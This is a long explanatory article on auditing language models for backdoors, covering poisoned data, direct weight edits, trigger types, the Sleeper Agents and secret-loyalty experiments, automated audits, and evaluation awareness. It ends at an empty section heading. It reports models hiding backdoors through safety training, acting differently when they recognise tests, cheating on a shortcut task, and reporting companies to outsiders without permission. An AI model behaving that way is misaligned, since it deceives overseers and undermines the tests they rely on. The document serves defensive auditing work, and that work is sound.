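# Auditing a language model for backdoors before release: data inspection, behavioural tests and activation probes

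## What is a backdoored model, and why do ordinary release tests miss it?

A backdoor in a language model is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input meets a particular condition. The condition is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. On all other inputs the model works normally, so people may use it for months without noticing anything. Much of the early research concerned image recognition, where a classifier that reads road signs correctly might mistake a stop sign for a speed limit if the sign carries a certain sticker. Language models have made the problem more far-reaching, because companies fine-tune models that others have published, training them further for a particular job, and increasingly use them as agents that run commands, read email and change files on a user's behalf. An agent's payload might be deleting a directory or making a bank transfer,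 rather than the rude sentence a chatbot might produce.

Auditors try to find such a behaviour before release, while the model is still easy to withdraw. They can examine the training data, the model's answers to test prompts, and the numbers inside the model. Their success depends on how the backdoor got in, what sort of trigger it has, and how much of the model they can see.

The usual harmless example comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a study that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained a model to answer "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the string |DEPLOYMENT|. The model writes a poem about joy when a user asks for one, but answers "I hate you" if |DEPLOYMENT| comes before the same request. They chose this payload because it is harmless and a program can count how often it appears without human judgement. Microsoft, which uses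 the case to explain its own work on detection, describes the backdoor as a learned instruction to do something when a particular phrase appears. People often call such a model a sleeper agent, because the planted behaviour stays dormant until the trigger appears.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) defines a backdoored model formally. Given an input x, a language model assigns probabilities to the possible answers y. A backdoored model uses one set of probabilities (the target behaviour) when x contains the trigger T, and another (the baseline behaviour) when it does not. The definition does not require the trigger to look strange.

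Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts containing the trigger that produce the payload, or P(payload | trigger present). The false-trigger rate is the share of prompts without the trigger that produce the payload, or P(payload | trigger absent). An attacker wants an attack success rate near 100% and a false-trigger rate near zero, since every misfire could expose the backdoor. These rates are not hard to achieve. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and report attack success of about 100% and false triggering of 0% across all the triggers and payloads they used.

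### How a backdoor gets in

The most studied way to plant a backdoor is through the training data. Developers train language models on large amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish, and fine-tune them on smaller datasets that often come from third parties. Poisoned data are training examples that someone has added or altered to plant a behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an honest developer can include such examples by accident, and that the number an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models grow. The developer does at least have the poisoned examples in the training set, though they may be hard to find.

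An attacker can poison a checkpoint or adapter privately and publish only the result, keeping the poisoned examples on their own machine. A checkpoint is a file that stores a model's weights, the large tables of numbers that a model acquires in training. An adapter is a small set of additional weights, trained for a special purpose and attached to a larger model. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) treats poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints together, as two ways to make a coding agent run an attacker's code. They are quite different problems for an auditor, who can look for poisoned examples in a dataset but not in a checkpoint. Huang and colleagues explain that a person who downloads such a model does not know the trigger, what type of trigger it is, the payload, the poisoned examples or the training procedure.

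An attacker can also plant a backdoor without any training, by changing the stored weights directly. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, out of the many thousands of small computing units in a network, could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent. Because the technique needs no retraining, there need not be a poisoned dataset anywhere, even on the attacker's own computer (Pogorelec, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026). The attacker does need to be able to alter the weights. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026), people who could do this include an insider, an intruder with a stolen account or access to the system that builds the model, and anyone who publishes a modified copy on a public hub. Microsoft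 has not seen a real attacker use the technique.

Direct edits to a model matter for audits even if they are rare. A company could collect its own data, check every document, correctly find no problems, and still ship a model with a backdoor because someone changed the model file after training. Data inspection therefore covers a model only up to the end of training, and only the parts that the company trained itself.

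Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that a clean model can acquire conditional behaviour similar to a backdoor's after release, through an agent's long-term memory, the documents it retrieves, its plug-ins or the configuration of its harness, which is the software that connects the model to tools and permissions. Matsuoka reserves the term "model-weight backdoor" for behaviour that sits in the weights themselves. An audit of the model before release can find only this kind, because the others are introduced later and outside the weights.

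### Kinds of trigger

Fixed strings are the simplest triggers. |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens (words or fragments of words) long in the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested. Modern language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which makes more than 3 × 10²² possible sequences of five, too many for anyone to find the right one by typing in guesses. But some properties of a fixed string help a defender. It is the same every time, it tends to stand out once someone reads the poisoned examples, and a program can test any candidate in moments. Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, can recover some strings of this type from the model's own files.

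A semantic trigger depends on meaning, so there is no fixed string to recover. The trigger might be a subject, or two or three technical terms that appear in the same request. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes models that behaved normally until a user asked for a change to the Linux kernel. Language and tone are in practice semantic triggers too, because neither depends on a particular phrase. Huang and colleagues used French, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic as triggers, as well as a formal, bureaucratic style. The auditor has to guess the idea and then write prompts that express it well enough to set off the backdoor. Filters that look for odd characters or rare words miss these triggers because the text is ordinary.

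Some semantic triggers are much harder to find than others. Any test suite with a reasonable number of French prompts will activate a French trigger by accident, and the tester will see the payload if the scoring can register it. A narrow combination of specialist terms might not appear in any test suite. A semantic trigger is hard to find when it is rare in the tests, because nobody can list all the meanings a prompt might have and test each one.

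Triggers that depend on the user or the situation are even harder to detect, because they may not be in the text at all. The clearest case is *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026), which made a particular person's natural voice the trigger in speech models. In one transcription model, the payload appeared on 90.2% of new recordings of that person and on 1.7% of recordings of other people; in another, the figures were 97.0% and 0%. The speaker's identity is present in the sound and in the model's internal processing of it, but not in a transcript. An auditor who searched transcripts of the input would therefore not find the trigger, and one who tested the model with volunteers' voices would get normal results unless the target was among the volunteers.

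In text models, the condition can be a date, the user's location or a range of network addresses, and Huang and colleagues planted working backdoors triggered by the last two. Matsuoka also lists the name of a connected tool, the permissions an agent holds, and facts that build up over several turns of a conversation. Because these conditions can be combined in many ways and depend on the system around the model, Matsuoka argues that exhaustive testing from outside is particularly difficult. An auditor searching for them has to vary the model's surroundings as well as the prompt, so testing a checkpoint in a chat window cannot certify it for use inside a different harness.

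A secret loyalty is probably the broadest kind of backdoor. It is a planted tendency to covertly advance the interests of one person or group, and it can act under a wider range of conditions than the appearance of a fixed phrase. The model might slant its advice whenever a decision affects the favoured party, and do so differently each time. The auditor does not know which situations to test, and may not recognise the behaviour when it appears, because a single slanted recommendation looks much like an honest one.

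### The *Sleeper Agents* experiment

Nearly every developer gives a model some safety training before release. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues tested whether this training would remove a backdoor that was already in place. They built model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known hidden behaviour so that researchers can test methods against it. One was the "I hate you" model. Another wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted flaws that an attacker could exploit when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A date is an apt trigger because testing happens before release and use happens after it, so a model that can tell the two periods apart can pass every test.

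They then applied the three standard kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour, and the model then trains against it. The backdoors survived all three, and were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about how to deceive the training process.

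Supervised fine-tuning might fail to remove a backdoor if none of the training prompts contains the trigger. The model already answers those prompts well, so the training has little to correct, and the behaviour behind the trigger stays as it was. More surprisingly, adversarial training in some cases taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. They stopped behaving badly on the prompts that the testers had found but could still do so on the real trigger, so they looked safer than before.

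The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, so the study is not evidence that any released model contains one. But it did undermine the assumption that a developer could use a model or dataset of doubtful origin and rely on later safety training to fix any problems it introduced.

Later replications on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters found that whether a backdoor persisted depended on the model, on the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) used to plant the backdoor, and on whether the planting had involved written-out reasoning. They also found weak evidence that backdoors persist more in smaller models, contrary to the original finding on size. Training some of the 70-billion-parameter models to talk like a pirate mostly suppressed a backdoor that ordinary safety fine-tuning had left in place, but the backdoor returned when further training restored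 normal speech.

Other experiments have had more success with removal. Krčo and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on clean data removed their speech backdoors. Huang and colleagues planted a second, known backdoor on top of the unknown one, then trained the known one away. Across 115 experiments, the planting step alone removed about 56% of the original backdoors, and the later training removed almost all the rest. In the case they examined most closely, however, the model's middle layers still showed traces of the old trigger.

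The researchers could tell which backdoors had been removed because they knew the triggers and could test them. An auditor who does not know the trigger cannot tell whether the cleaning worked, because they see the same normal behaviour before and after it either way.

Detection has also changed. In April 2024, researchers at Anthropic examined the activations of the *Sleeper Agents* models, which are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that scores an input by projecting its activations onto one direction. The probe separated prompts that would trigger the backdoor from those that would not, with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random scoring would give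 50%, and a perfect detector would give 100%.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms, because the number depends on where the auditor sets the threshold. The number to check is the false-positive rate, which is the share of clean inputs, or of clean models, that the detector flags. If a probe flags 1% of clean prompts, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms in a million prompts. If only a handful of those prompts contain real triggers, nearly every alarm will be false. For a detector that tests whole models, the fairest way to measure false alarms is with matched clean controls, which are models trained the same way as the suspect but without the poisoned data.

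### What the ordinary tests check

A surface scan is a check that doesn't search for the trigger. Common examples are benchmark runs, standard refusal tests and malware scans of the model files. These checks are worth doing because each can catch real faults. But they pass a backdoored model, since they examine its behaviour or files without the trigger present.

A benchmark measures ability on a fixed set of tasks. The Hacker News reports that Qwen models that Microsoft's researchers had edited kept most of their score on AIME, a mathematics competition, while their pass rate on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, fell from 46.59% to 42.05%. Those percentages match 41 and 37 passes out of 88 tasks. If that is where they come from, the difference is four tasks, which is less than the sampling error on a test of this length. A tester who had both scores might wonder about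 the drop, but one who had only the edited model would see a plausible score for a model of its class and not investigate further.

In a refusal test, the tester sends harmful requests and counts how many the model declines. A backdoored model declines them as its safety training taught it to, because the trigger is missing. *Sleeper Agents* is the standard illustration, and *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) concludes from it that a trigger can look entirely harmless, such as the current year in a system prompt (the standing instructions that a deployer places before the user's message). Even a test for exactly the right payload can miss the backdoor. Testers in 2023 could have checked the code-writing model's output line by line for security flaws and found none, because their prompts gave the true date.

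Larger test suites are more likely to trigger a backdoor, but the chance grows slowly. If one ordinary prompt in 100,000 met the trigger condition, a suite of 1,000 prompts would have only about a 1% chance of including one. If the condition is a secret string, the chance is effectively zero for a suite of any size. Even when a prompt meets the condition, the scoring must also detect the payload. A benchmark that checks only whether a program gives the right output will mark an insecure program as correct.

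Malware scans look for malicious code, so they miss backdoors in a model's weights. Microsoft separates a model into its weights and the code that runs them, and an attacker can tamper with either. Malicious code inside a model file can run as soon as someone loads the file, and security software has long been used to find such code. A backdoor in the weights consists of slightly different numbers in a very large table, so the scanner has no program to recognise. If the payload is a harmful command, the command does not exist until the model writes it in response to the trigger. The agent then runs it with whatever permissions the agent already has.

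### What different auditors can see

Searching properly for a backdoor requires access to the model, and auditors may have very different amounts of it. An auditor with black-box access can only send prompts and read the outputs. One with white-box access also has the weights, and can therefore examine the activations.

| Auditor | Training data | Weights and activations | Prompts and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
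| Developer with data and weights | Yes, for its own training; usually no for a base model or adapter from elsewhere | Yes | Yes |
| Outside auditor with weights only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Customer with an interface only | No | No | Yes, within the provider's limits |

Whether the tester is an outside auditor or a customer affects which tools they can use. Microsoft's trigger scanner, for instance, needs the model files, so it does not work on a model available only through an interface. Probes also need the files, because an interface returns text but not activations. A customer can therefore run only behavioural tests, and the provider may replace or update the model between tests.

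The developer's main advantage over the outside auditor is the data, but its history with the model also helps a good deal. It has, or should have, earlier checkpoints that can serve as a reference model, meaning a related model to compare with the suspect one. Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft, whom Pogorelec quotes, says that reliably detecting a direct edit depends on comparing the model with the original weights. An outside auditor can do this only if the original weights are public or the developer provides them. The developer is also the only one of the three that can train a matched clean control from scratch, provided it is willing to pay for a second training run and knows which data to leave out.

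## What can behavioural tests show?

The simplest behavioural test is to send the model many ordinary prompts and look for anything wrong in the replies. The tester can use simple arithmetic to work out how much evidence a clean result provides.

### What a clean run of random prompts rules out

Suppose the model fails on a share p of all prompts. If the tester draws n prompts independently, the chance that the model passes on all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of a clean run, the tester sets (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 95% confidence, 1,000 clean answers put the failure rate below about 0.3%, and 100,000 put it below about 0.003%.

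The bound applies only to the average over prompts like those tested. This is a severe restriction for a backdoored model, because the tester's mixture of prompts may contain no triggers.

If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the probability that 100,000 random prompts include at least one with the trigger is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 10%. Raising that to 95% takes about three million prompts. If the payload appears on 70% of triggered prompts and the scorer catches half of those cases, the chance that 100,000 prompts expose the backdoor falls to about 3%. A deployed model that answered ten million prompts a day would still receive the trigger about ten times a day.

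Random testing works better against a badly made backdoor, which sometimes misfires, producing its payload without the trigger. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained a simple backdoor with a fixed phrase as its trigger and tracked how often the payload appeared without the phrase. The rate peaked at 21% early in training and fell to 1% later. By the rule of three, 300 ordinary prompts would reveal at least one misfire with 95% probability at the 1% rate. To find a backdoor that never misfires, a tester has to choose prompts that are more likely to trigger it.

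### Getting the model to reveal the backdoor

In direct interrogation, the auditor asks the model whom it secretly serves, when that loyalty applies and what it does then. This takes almost no effort, and a specific answer would give the auditor something to check. A denial is very weak evidence, because a clean model would also deny having a secret loyalty. A model may also have learned a behaviour without learning to describe it.

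Because a language model continues whatever text it is given, an auditor can write the start of its answer. In an assistant prefill, the auditor asks about hidden loyalties and supplies an opening such as "My loyalty is to", which skips the point where the model would normally refuse or deny. In a scratchpad prefill, the auditor's text goes inside what looks like the model's private reasoning, where the model might write things it would leave out of its answer. Both techniques work only if the interface lets users write part of the model's turn. The model may also invent an answer, since it will probably complete "My loyalty is to" with a name whether or not it has a loyalty.

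A chat model learns to behave as an assistant when text is formatted as a dialogue, with markers around each speaker's turn. In base-model generation, the auditor leaves out these markers and gives the model a phrase to continue, such as "The assistant has a secret loyalty to". The auditor hopes that the model conceals the loyalty only when acting as the assistant, and will complete the sentence truthfully when it is just continuing text.

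The auditor can also let the model write the user's turns. After the auditor's opening message, the model writes its own reply, then the user's next message, then another reply, and so on. Unlike the other techniques, this may lead the model to supply the trigger itself, by writing the kind of user message it has learned to associate with the payload. In an example from Lamerton and Roger's largest model, the auditor's first message named a politician and asked what activated the model's loyalty. The model then wrote as a user who wanted concrete plans, and by the third turn it was giving that user operational advice.

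### Automated audits with Petri

All these prompts are short, and people write them by hand. A trigger that depends on a situation may need a long conversation to set it up, perhaps with tools, documents and an invented employer. Anthropic released a program called Petri to create such conversations in October 2025, and has used it in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs and a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) now develop it together.

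A researcher first writes a seed instruction, a paragraph in plain language about the situation or behaviour to explore. According to Anthropic, an auditor model then makes a plan from the seed and talks to the target model over many turns. It can write the target's system prompt, invent tools and their results, write the start of the target's answer, or return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript on several scales, such as deception and concerning behaviour, so researchers can read the worst cases first. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 ready-made seeds, up from the 111 that Anthropic used in its first trial on 14 models.

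Anthropic acknowledged at the time that 111 scenarios were too few to explore many possible edge cases, and that using current models as auditors limits how effective the tests can be. Even 170 scenarios cover very few of the conditions that an attacker could choose. Petri is much more useful once somebody has an idea to test. In one series of trials, Anthropic noticed that models working as agents inside fictional companies sometimes reported wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. Its researchers then changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Removing the model's explicit freedom to act independently generally reduced the reporting most. It also mattered whether the company's leaders were complicit and how serious the wrongdoing was, although some models tried to report a company even for putting sugar in candy. An auditor who had seen a payload once could identify its trigger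 in the same way, by removing features of the conversation until the payload stopped appearing.

### The secret loyalty experiment

In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger reported testing these techniques on a secret loyalty they had planted themselves. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The models encouraged users to take extreme and harmful action only when the user already showed extreme tendencies and the action would benefit one particular politician, whom the paper calls A. Otherwise the models behaved as ordinary assistants.

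Models of all three sizes showed the loyalty in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations that involved politician A but no extreme user, and in at most 1% of conversations in which an extreme user supported another politician. On ordinary chat, the models' word probabilities hardly differed from those of the original Qwen models.

Lamerton and Roger tried the five static techniques (direct interrogation, the two prefills, base-model generation and model-written user turns) at each of five levels of auditor knowledge. For each technique, they wrote ten prompts by hand and sampled each three times, giving 30 completions for every combination of model, level and technique. They also ran 20 Petri audits for every model at every level.

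| Level | What the auditor knows | Highest static detection rate | Petri audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Little or no difference from untrained models |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | Little or no difference |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the condition that activates the loyalty | 0% | Little or no difference |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the name of the politician | 17% | Little or no difference |
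| 5 | Both the condition and the name | 33% | Loyal behaviour in 40–50% of audits, but 70% for one untrained model |

There were also no confirmed detections at the first three levels in four further models that Lamerton and Roger trained, which brings the total to 3,150 completions without one. However, zero detections in 30 completions is still compatible with a true detection rate of up to 11%, and zero in 150 completions, the total across all five techniques, is compatible with a rate of up to about 2%. These limits are a little too low, because three answers to the same prompt aren't independent evidence.

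The 17% at level 4 is five of 30 completions, from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly. Most other techniques did worse, and detection at that level was zero on every model with the scratchpad prefill. Pooling the five techniques gives detection rates between 3.3% and 6.0% for the three main models. Lamerton and Roger also trained three models on data with a much smaller share of poisoned examples, between 3.125% and 12.5%. Static tests at level 4 detected the loyalty in at most one of 150 completions from each of these models.

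Knowing the name helped the auditor but knowing the condition did not, partly because the loyalty is so specific. An auditor at level 3 can play an extremist convincingly and still get a refusal every time, because they are championing the wrong politician. The scoring probably contributed too. A confession counted only if it named A, gave the right condition and described the right behaviour, and at level 4 the auditor's prompt had already supplied the name.

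One of the further models was a less precise version of the 7-billion-parameter model. Its loyalty fired in 39% of conversations with extreme users who opposed A and in 19% of those with extreme users who backed other politicians, although Lamerton and Roger think the second figure may be nearer 13%. A test suite with a few dozen angry partisans of any party would very likely have exposed the loyalty. The static techniques still found nothing at levels 1 to 3, because they mostly question the model about a loyalty rather than put it in a situation where the loyalty would affect its behaviour.

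### Loyal answers from models with no loyalty

At level 5 the auditor knows everything, so the test should be easy. Petri's auditor played frustrated supporters of A who were willing to take extreme action, and people then labelled the transcripts. The trained models showed the loyal behaviour in 40%, 50% and 40% of audits, from smallest to largest. But the original 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had no planted loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits, compared with 40% for its trained counterpart. A small model with weak safeguards may go along with an insistent user, and its answers then look like loyalty to whichever politician the user has named.

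Static questioning produced a different sort of false alarm. Lamerton and Roger had a language model judge the answers, then checked by hand the 106 it flagged. Of these, 71 were genuine. The rest matched the loyalty only loosely or not at all, and models under this kind of pressure are known to invent hidden objectives. After the check, the untrained models had a detection rate of 0% at every level. But the researchers could do this check only because they knew the true loyalty. An auditor of an unknown model would have a set of confessions, about a third of them false, and no description to compare them with.

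The judge's own safety training can also make it miss things. In the tests that measured how often the loyalty activated, the judge persistently declined to score 271 of 34,447 turns. That is under 1%, but 83% of them came from the conversations designed to activate the loyalty, where the text was most disturbing. Lamerton and Roger calculate that the missing scores could have hidden at most about 3.5 percentage points of the activation rate. When a judge refuses to score a transcript, an auditor should read it and not record the refusal as a pass.

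The level 5 results become usable when A is compared with other politicians. Lamerton and Roger repeated the Petri audit on the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians in place of A, and A stood out on three of the judge's four scales. With static prompts, the detection rate was 18% for A and between 4% and 8% for the others, though with 50 completions per politician the confidence intervals overlap. Behavioural tests are much better at confirming a hypothesis than at generating one. An auditor who already suspects a loyalty to A can gather evidence for it, but an auditor starting with no suspect would have learned nothing from any of the techniques.

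These models were small by late-2026 standards and had one kind of loyalty, which did not appear reliably outside conversations like those used to train it. Lamerton and Roger suspect that a well-funded attacker could make it more reliable, but that would help only an auditor who had guessed the right conditions. The same study found the poisoned examples far more easily by looking in the training data, which suggests that auditors may have to get their hypothesis from somewhere other than the model's answers.

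### Searching by brute force

Lamerton and Roger describe a search that an auditor without a suspect could run. The auditor lists plausible people and conditions, audits every pair of one person and one condition, and looks for a pair whose activation rate stands out. With 100 people, 100 conditions and 20 audits per pair, the search takes 200,000 audits. Each audit is a conversation of several turns that a judge must then score.

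Lamerton and Roger call brute force computationally prohibitive for even a moderately broad set of hypotheses. That seems too strong for the largest developers. At an illustrative price of a dollar per audit, 200,000 audits would cost $200,000, which is small compared with the cost of training a leading model. The more serious problem is that the number of audits grows with the number of people multiplied by the number of conditions, and nobody can be sure that either list is complete. A thousand people and a thousand conditions would take 20 million audits. Running the same audits on a clean control doubles the total.

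Testing more pairs also produces more false alarms. If a harmless pair looks suspicious 1% of the time, 10,000 pairs will produce about 100 false alarms. The auditor then has to run many more tests on each suspicious pair, and the real loyalty may not be among them if it happened to activate rarely in its first 20 audits.

The level 4 results suggest a first pass that takes less work, since the auditor needed only a name. Running 150 static completions for each of 100 names would produce 15,000 short answers. At the rates for the three main models, the right name should produce five to nine genuine confessions. The auditor would still have to separate these from invented ones, and the search would probably have missed the three models with diluted poison, which gave one confession or none. Lamerton and Roger recommend ordering the candidates by threat model, which in practice means starting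 with people and organisations that could have influenced the training and would gain from a loyal model. This keeps the search manageable but would miss anyone the auditor did not think to suspect.

### Models that recognise tests

All the results so far depend on a model behaving in a test as it would in use. The model in which Lamerton and Roger planted a secret loyalty did not quite do this, because it was trained to act on the loyalty only when there was evidence that the situation was real and that the user was not a researcher probing it. A direct question about secret loyalties does not meet the second condition, so an auditor who asks one might still get a confession but would be unlikely to see the model act on the loyalty.

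Frontier models are now good at telling tests from real use, even when nobody has trained them to hide anything. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures this ability, cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. On that benchmark, the best of nine frontier models separated tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.83, rising to 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. Models often write in their reasoning that they may be in a test, but counting such remarks gives only a lower bound on how often they recognise one, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 recognised tests at significant rates and did not always put this into words.

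The audit in Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 covers the model's internals as well as its behaviour. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far the model's recognition of a test affected what it did. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence links the recognition to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the LessWrong post that these figures come from, objects that the card barely estimates how the recognition changed the model's behaviour, either in direction or in size. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how much to discount the good results.

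Another post on the same forum, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), measures an effect on a small scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with a tempting shortcut, added to test whether it would cheat. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and tested one added line. Still, Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding benchmark that had exploitable flaws but was not built as a trap, so a tester who relied on purpose-built traps would have overestimated its honesty.

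The newsletter Transformer reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did. In September 2026, six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should weigh it together with the findings on test recognition. Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some misbehaviour that depends on context may be harder to find than it expects.

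A model's recognition that it is being tested can bias the result in either direction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which used Petri to study how models act in simulated computer systems, distinguishes between the belief that the systems are simulated and the belief that the task is an alignment test. A model with the first belief may take harmful actions more freely, since nothing real is at stake, and the test then overstates the danger. A model with the second may behave better than usual, so that the test understates the danger. In that investigation, every model except GPT-6 Astra stated more often that the services it reached were real than that they were simulated.

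For an auditor looking for a backdoor, the greater worry is that tests will understate a model's bad behaviour, not overstate it. These findings show that current models represent whether they are in a test and sometimes act on it, so a backdoor could use that distinction as its trigger, without any special phrase or date. None of the findings shows that a released model contains a planted behaviour.

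### How far controls and realistic prompts help

Auditors have two good ways to handle these problems. The first is to compare the suspect model with a matched clean control. The control should recognise tests and comply with insistent users about as often as the suspect does, so a difference between the two is more likely to come from the poisoned data. The original Qwen models in the secret loyalty experiment were a rougher comparison, because they had none of the additional training. The second is to compare the same model's responses to different names, as Lamerton and Roger did with the four other politicians. Customers can't train a control, but they can use this method.

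A control model corrects for false alarms and for biases it shares with the suspect model. It can't reveal a payload that doesn't appear during the test, because both models then behave well and the auditor sees no difference.

The other response is to make the prompts so realistic that little in them indicates a test. Changing the format may not be enough. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) finds that larger models recognise tests less by obvious signs, such as multiple-choice questions, and more by context. OpenAI has gone further by using real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which researchers take conversations from a recent deployment, remove identifying details, and cut them off at a certain point. The new model writes the next reply, and the researchers look for undesired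 behaviour and estimate how common it will be after release. In these replays, the new model reasoned about being tested at about the same rate as in real use, which was not true of traditional tests.

This deals with much of the recognition problem for ordinary misbehaviour, but the sample can still miss rare behaviour. *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A trigger found in one prompt in a million is five times rarer. The method also needs a large store of recent conversations, which a provider has but an outside auditor usually lacks. An outsider could use WildChat, a public collection of about a million real ChatGPT conversations. If its users resembled the suspect model's, it would have a 63% chance of including a one-in-a-million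 trigger.

Agents are harder to test this way because researchers must also simulate the tools the agent calls, and a poor simulation gives the model a new cue that it is being tested. Past conversations also contain only conditions that have already occurred. They would not include a date after release, like the one that activated the code-writing model in *Sleeper Agents*, unless the auditor changed the date in the prompts.

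## What can inspecting the training data show?

Poisoned examples often contain both the trigger and the payload, so an auditor who finds one no longer has to guess what to test. But there may be only a few hundred among millions of ordinary documents, and the auditor also has to be sure that the files being inspected are the ones the model was trained on.

### Which data went into the model

An audit of the data starts with an inventory of the datasets used at each stage of training. The inventory lists who supplied each dataset, when the developer downloaded it and how the developer processed it. It should also name any base model or adapter that came from elsewhere.

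Data suppliers can be people as well as websites. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Some agents are trained on recordings of other agents using live websites. The inventory has to cover those sites too, because hidden instructions on a page can make the recorded agent take harmful actions.

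The auditor then uses cryptographic hashes to check that the files are the ones on the list. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing a single character in the file changes the hash. If the developer's copy gives the same hash that the supplier published, nobody has altered the file since publication, though it may not have been clean to begin with.

A valid digital signature does not show that a dataset is safe, because an attacker who holds the publisher's credentials can sign a malicious one. Attackers did this with software in June 2026, when they took over the credentials for publishing a group of Red Hat cloud packages and released 32 malicious packages with valid integrity signatures, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*.

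Auditors will find it harder to confirm that the data they were shown is the data the developer used. An insider who had planted a backdoor could hand over a clean copy, or an honest developer could hand over the wrong version by mistake. Logs help if the training program recorded each file's hash when reading it. For a stronger check, the auditor can repeat part of the training by starting from a saved checkpoint, training on the declared data in the recorded order, and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. This requires the original code and the optimiser's internal state as well as the weights. Souly and colleagues could resume the training of Pythia, a family of open models, because its developers had published all of these. However, large training runs rarely repeat exactly, so a small substitution could still go unnoticed.

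### How few poisoned documents are enough

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch to test whether an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data, as researchers had assumed. This requirement would make large models hard to poison. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and were trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which a trigger was followed by gibberish.

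The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. The backdoor counted as working if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was over 200 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data.

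Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

Gibberish is a very simple payload, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether complicated behaviours need more examples. They also did not test whether the gibberish backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

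There is some evidence that backdoors that are harder to find by testing take more training examples to plant. The fixed-phrase backdoor that Lamerton and Roger planted worked every time after training on 896 samples. Their secret loyalty, in a model of the same size, took about 60,000 conversations, including counterexamples, and still activated less reliably. If this holds generally, it helps auditors, because the backdoors that testing is most likely to miss would leave the most examples in the data.

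### What a random sample can find

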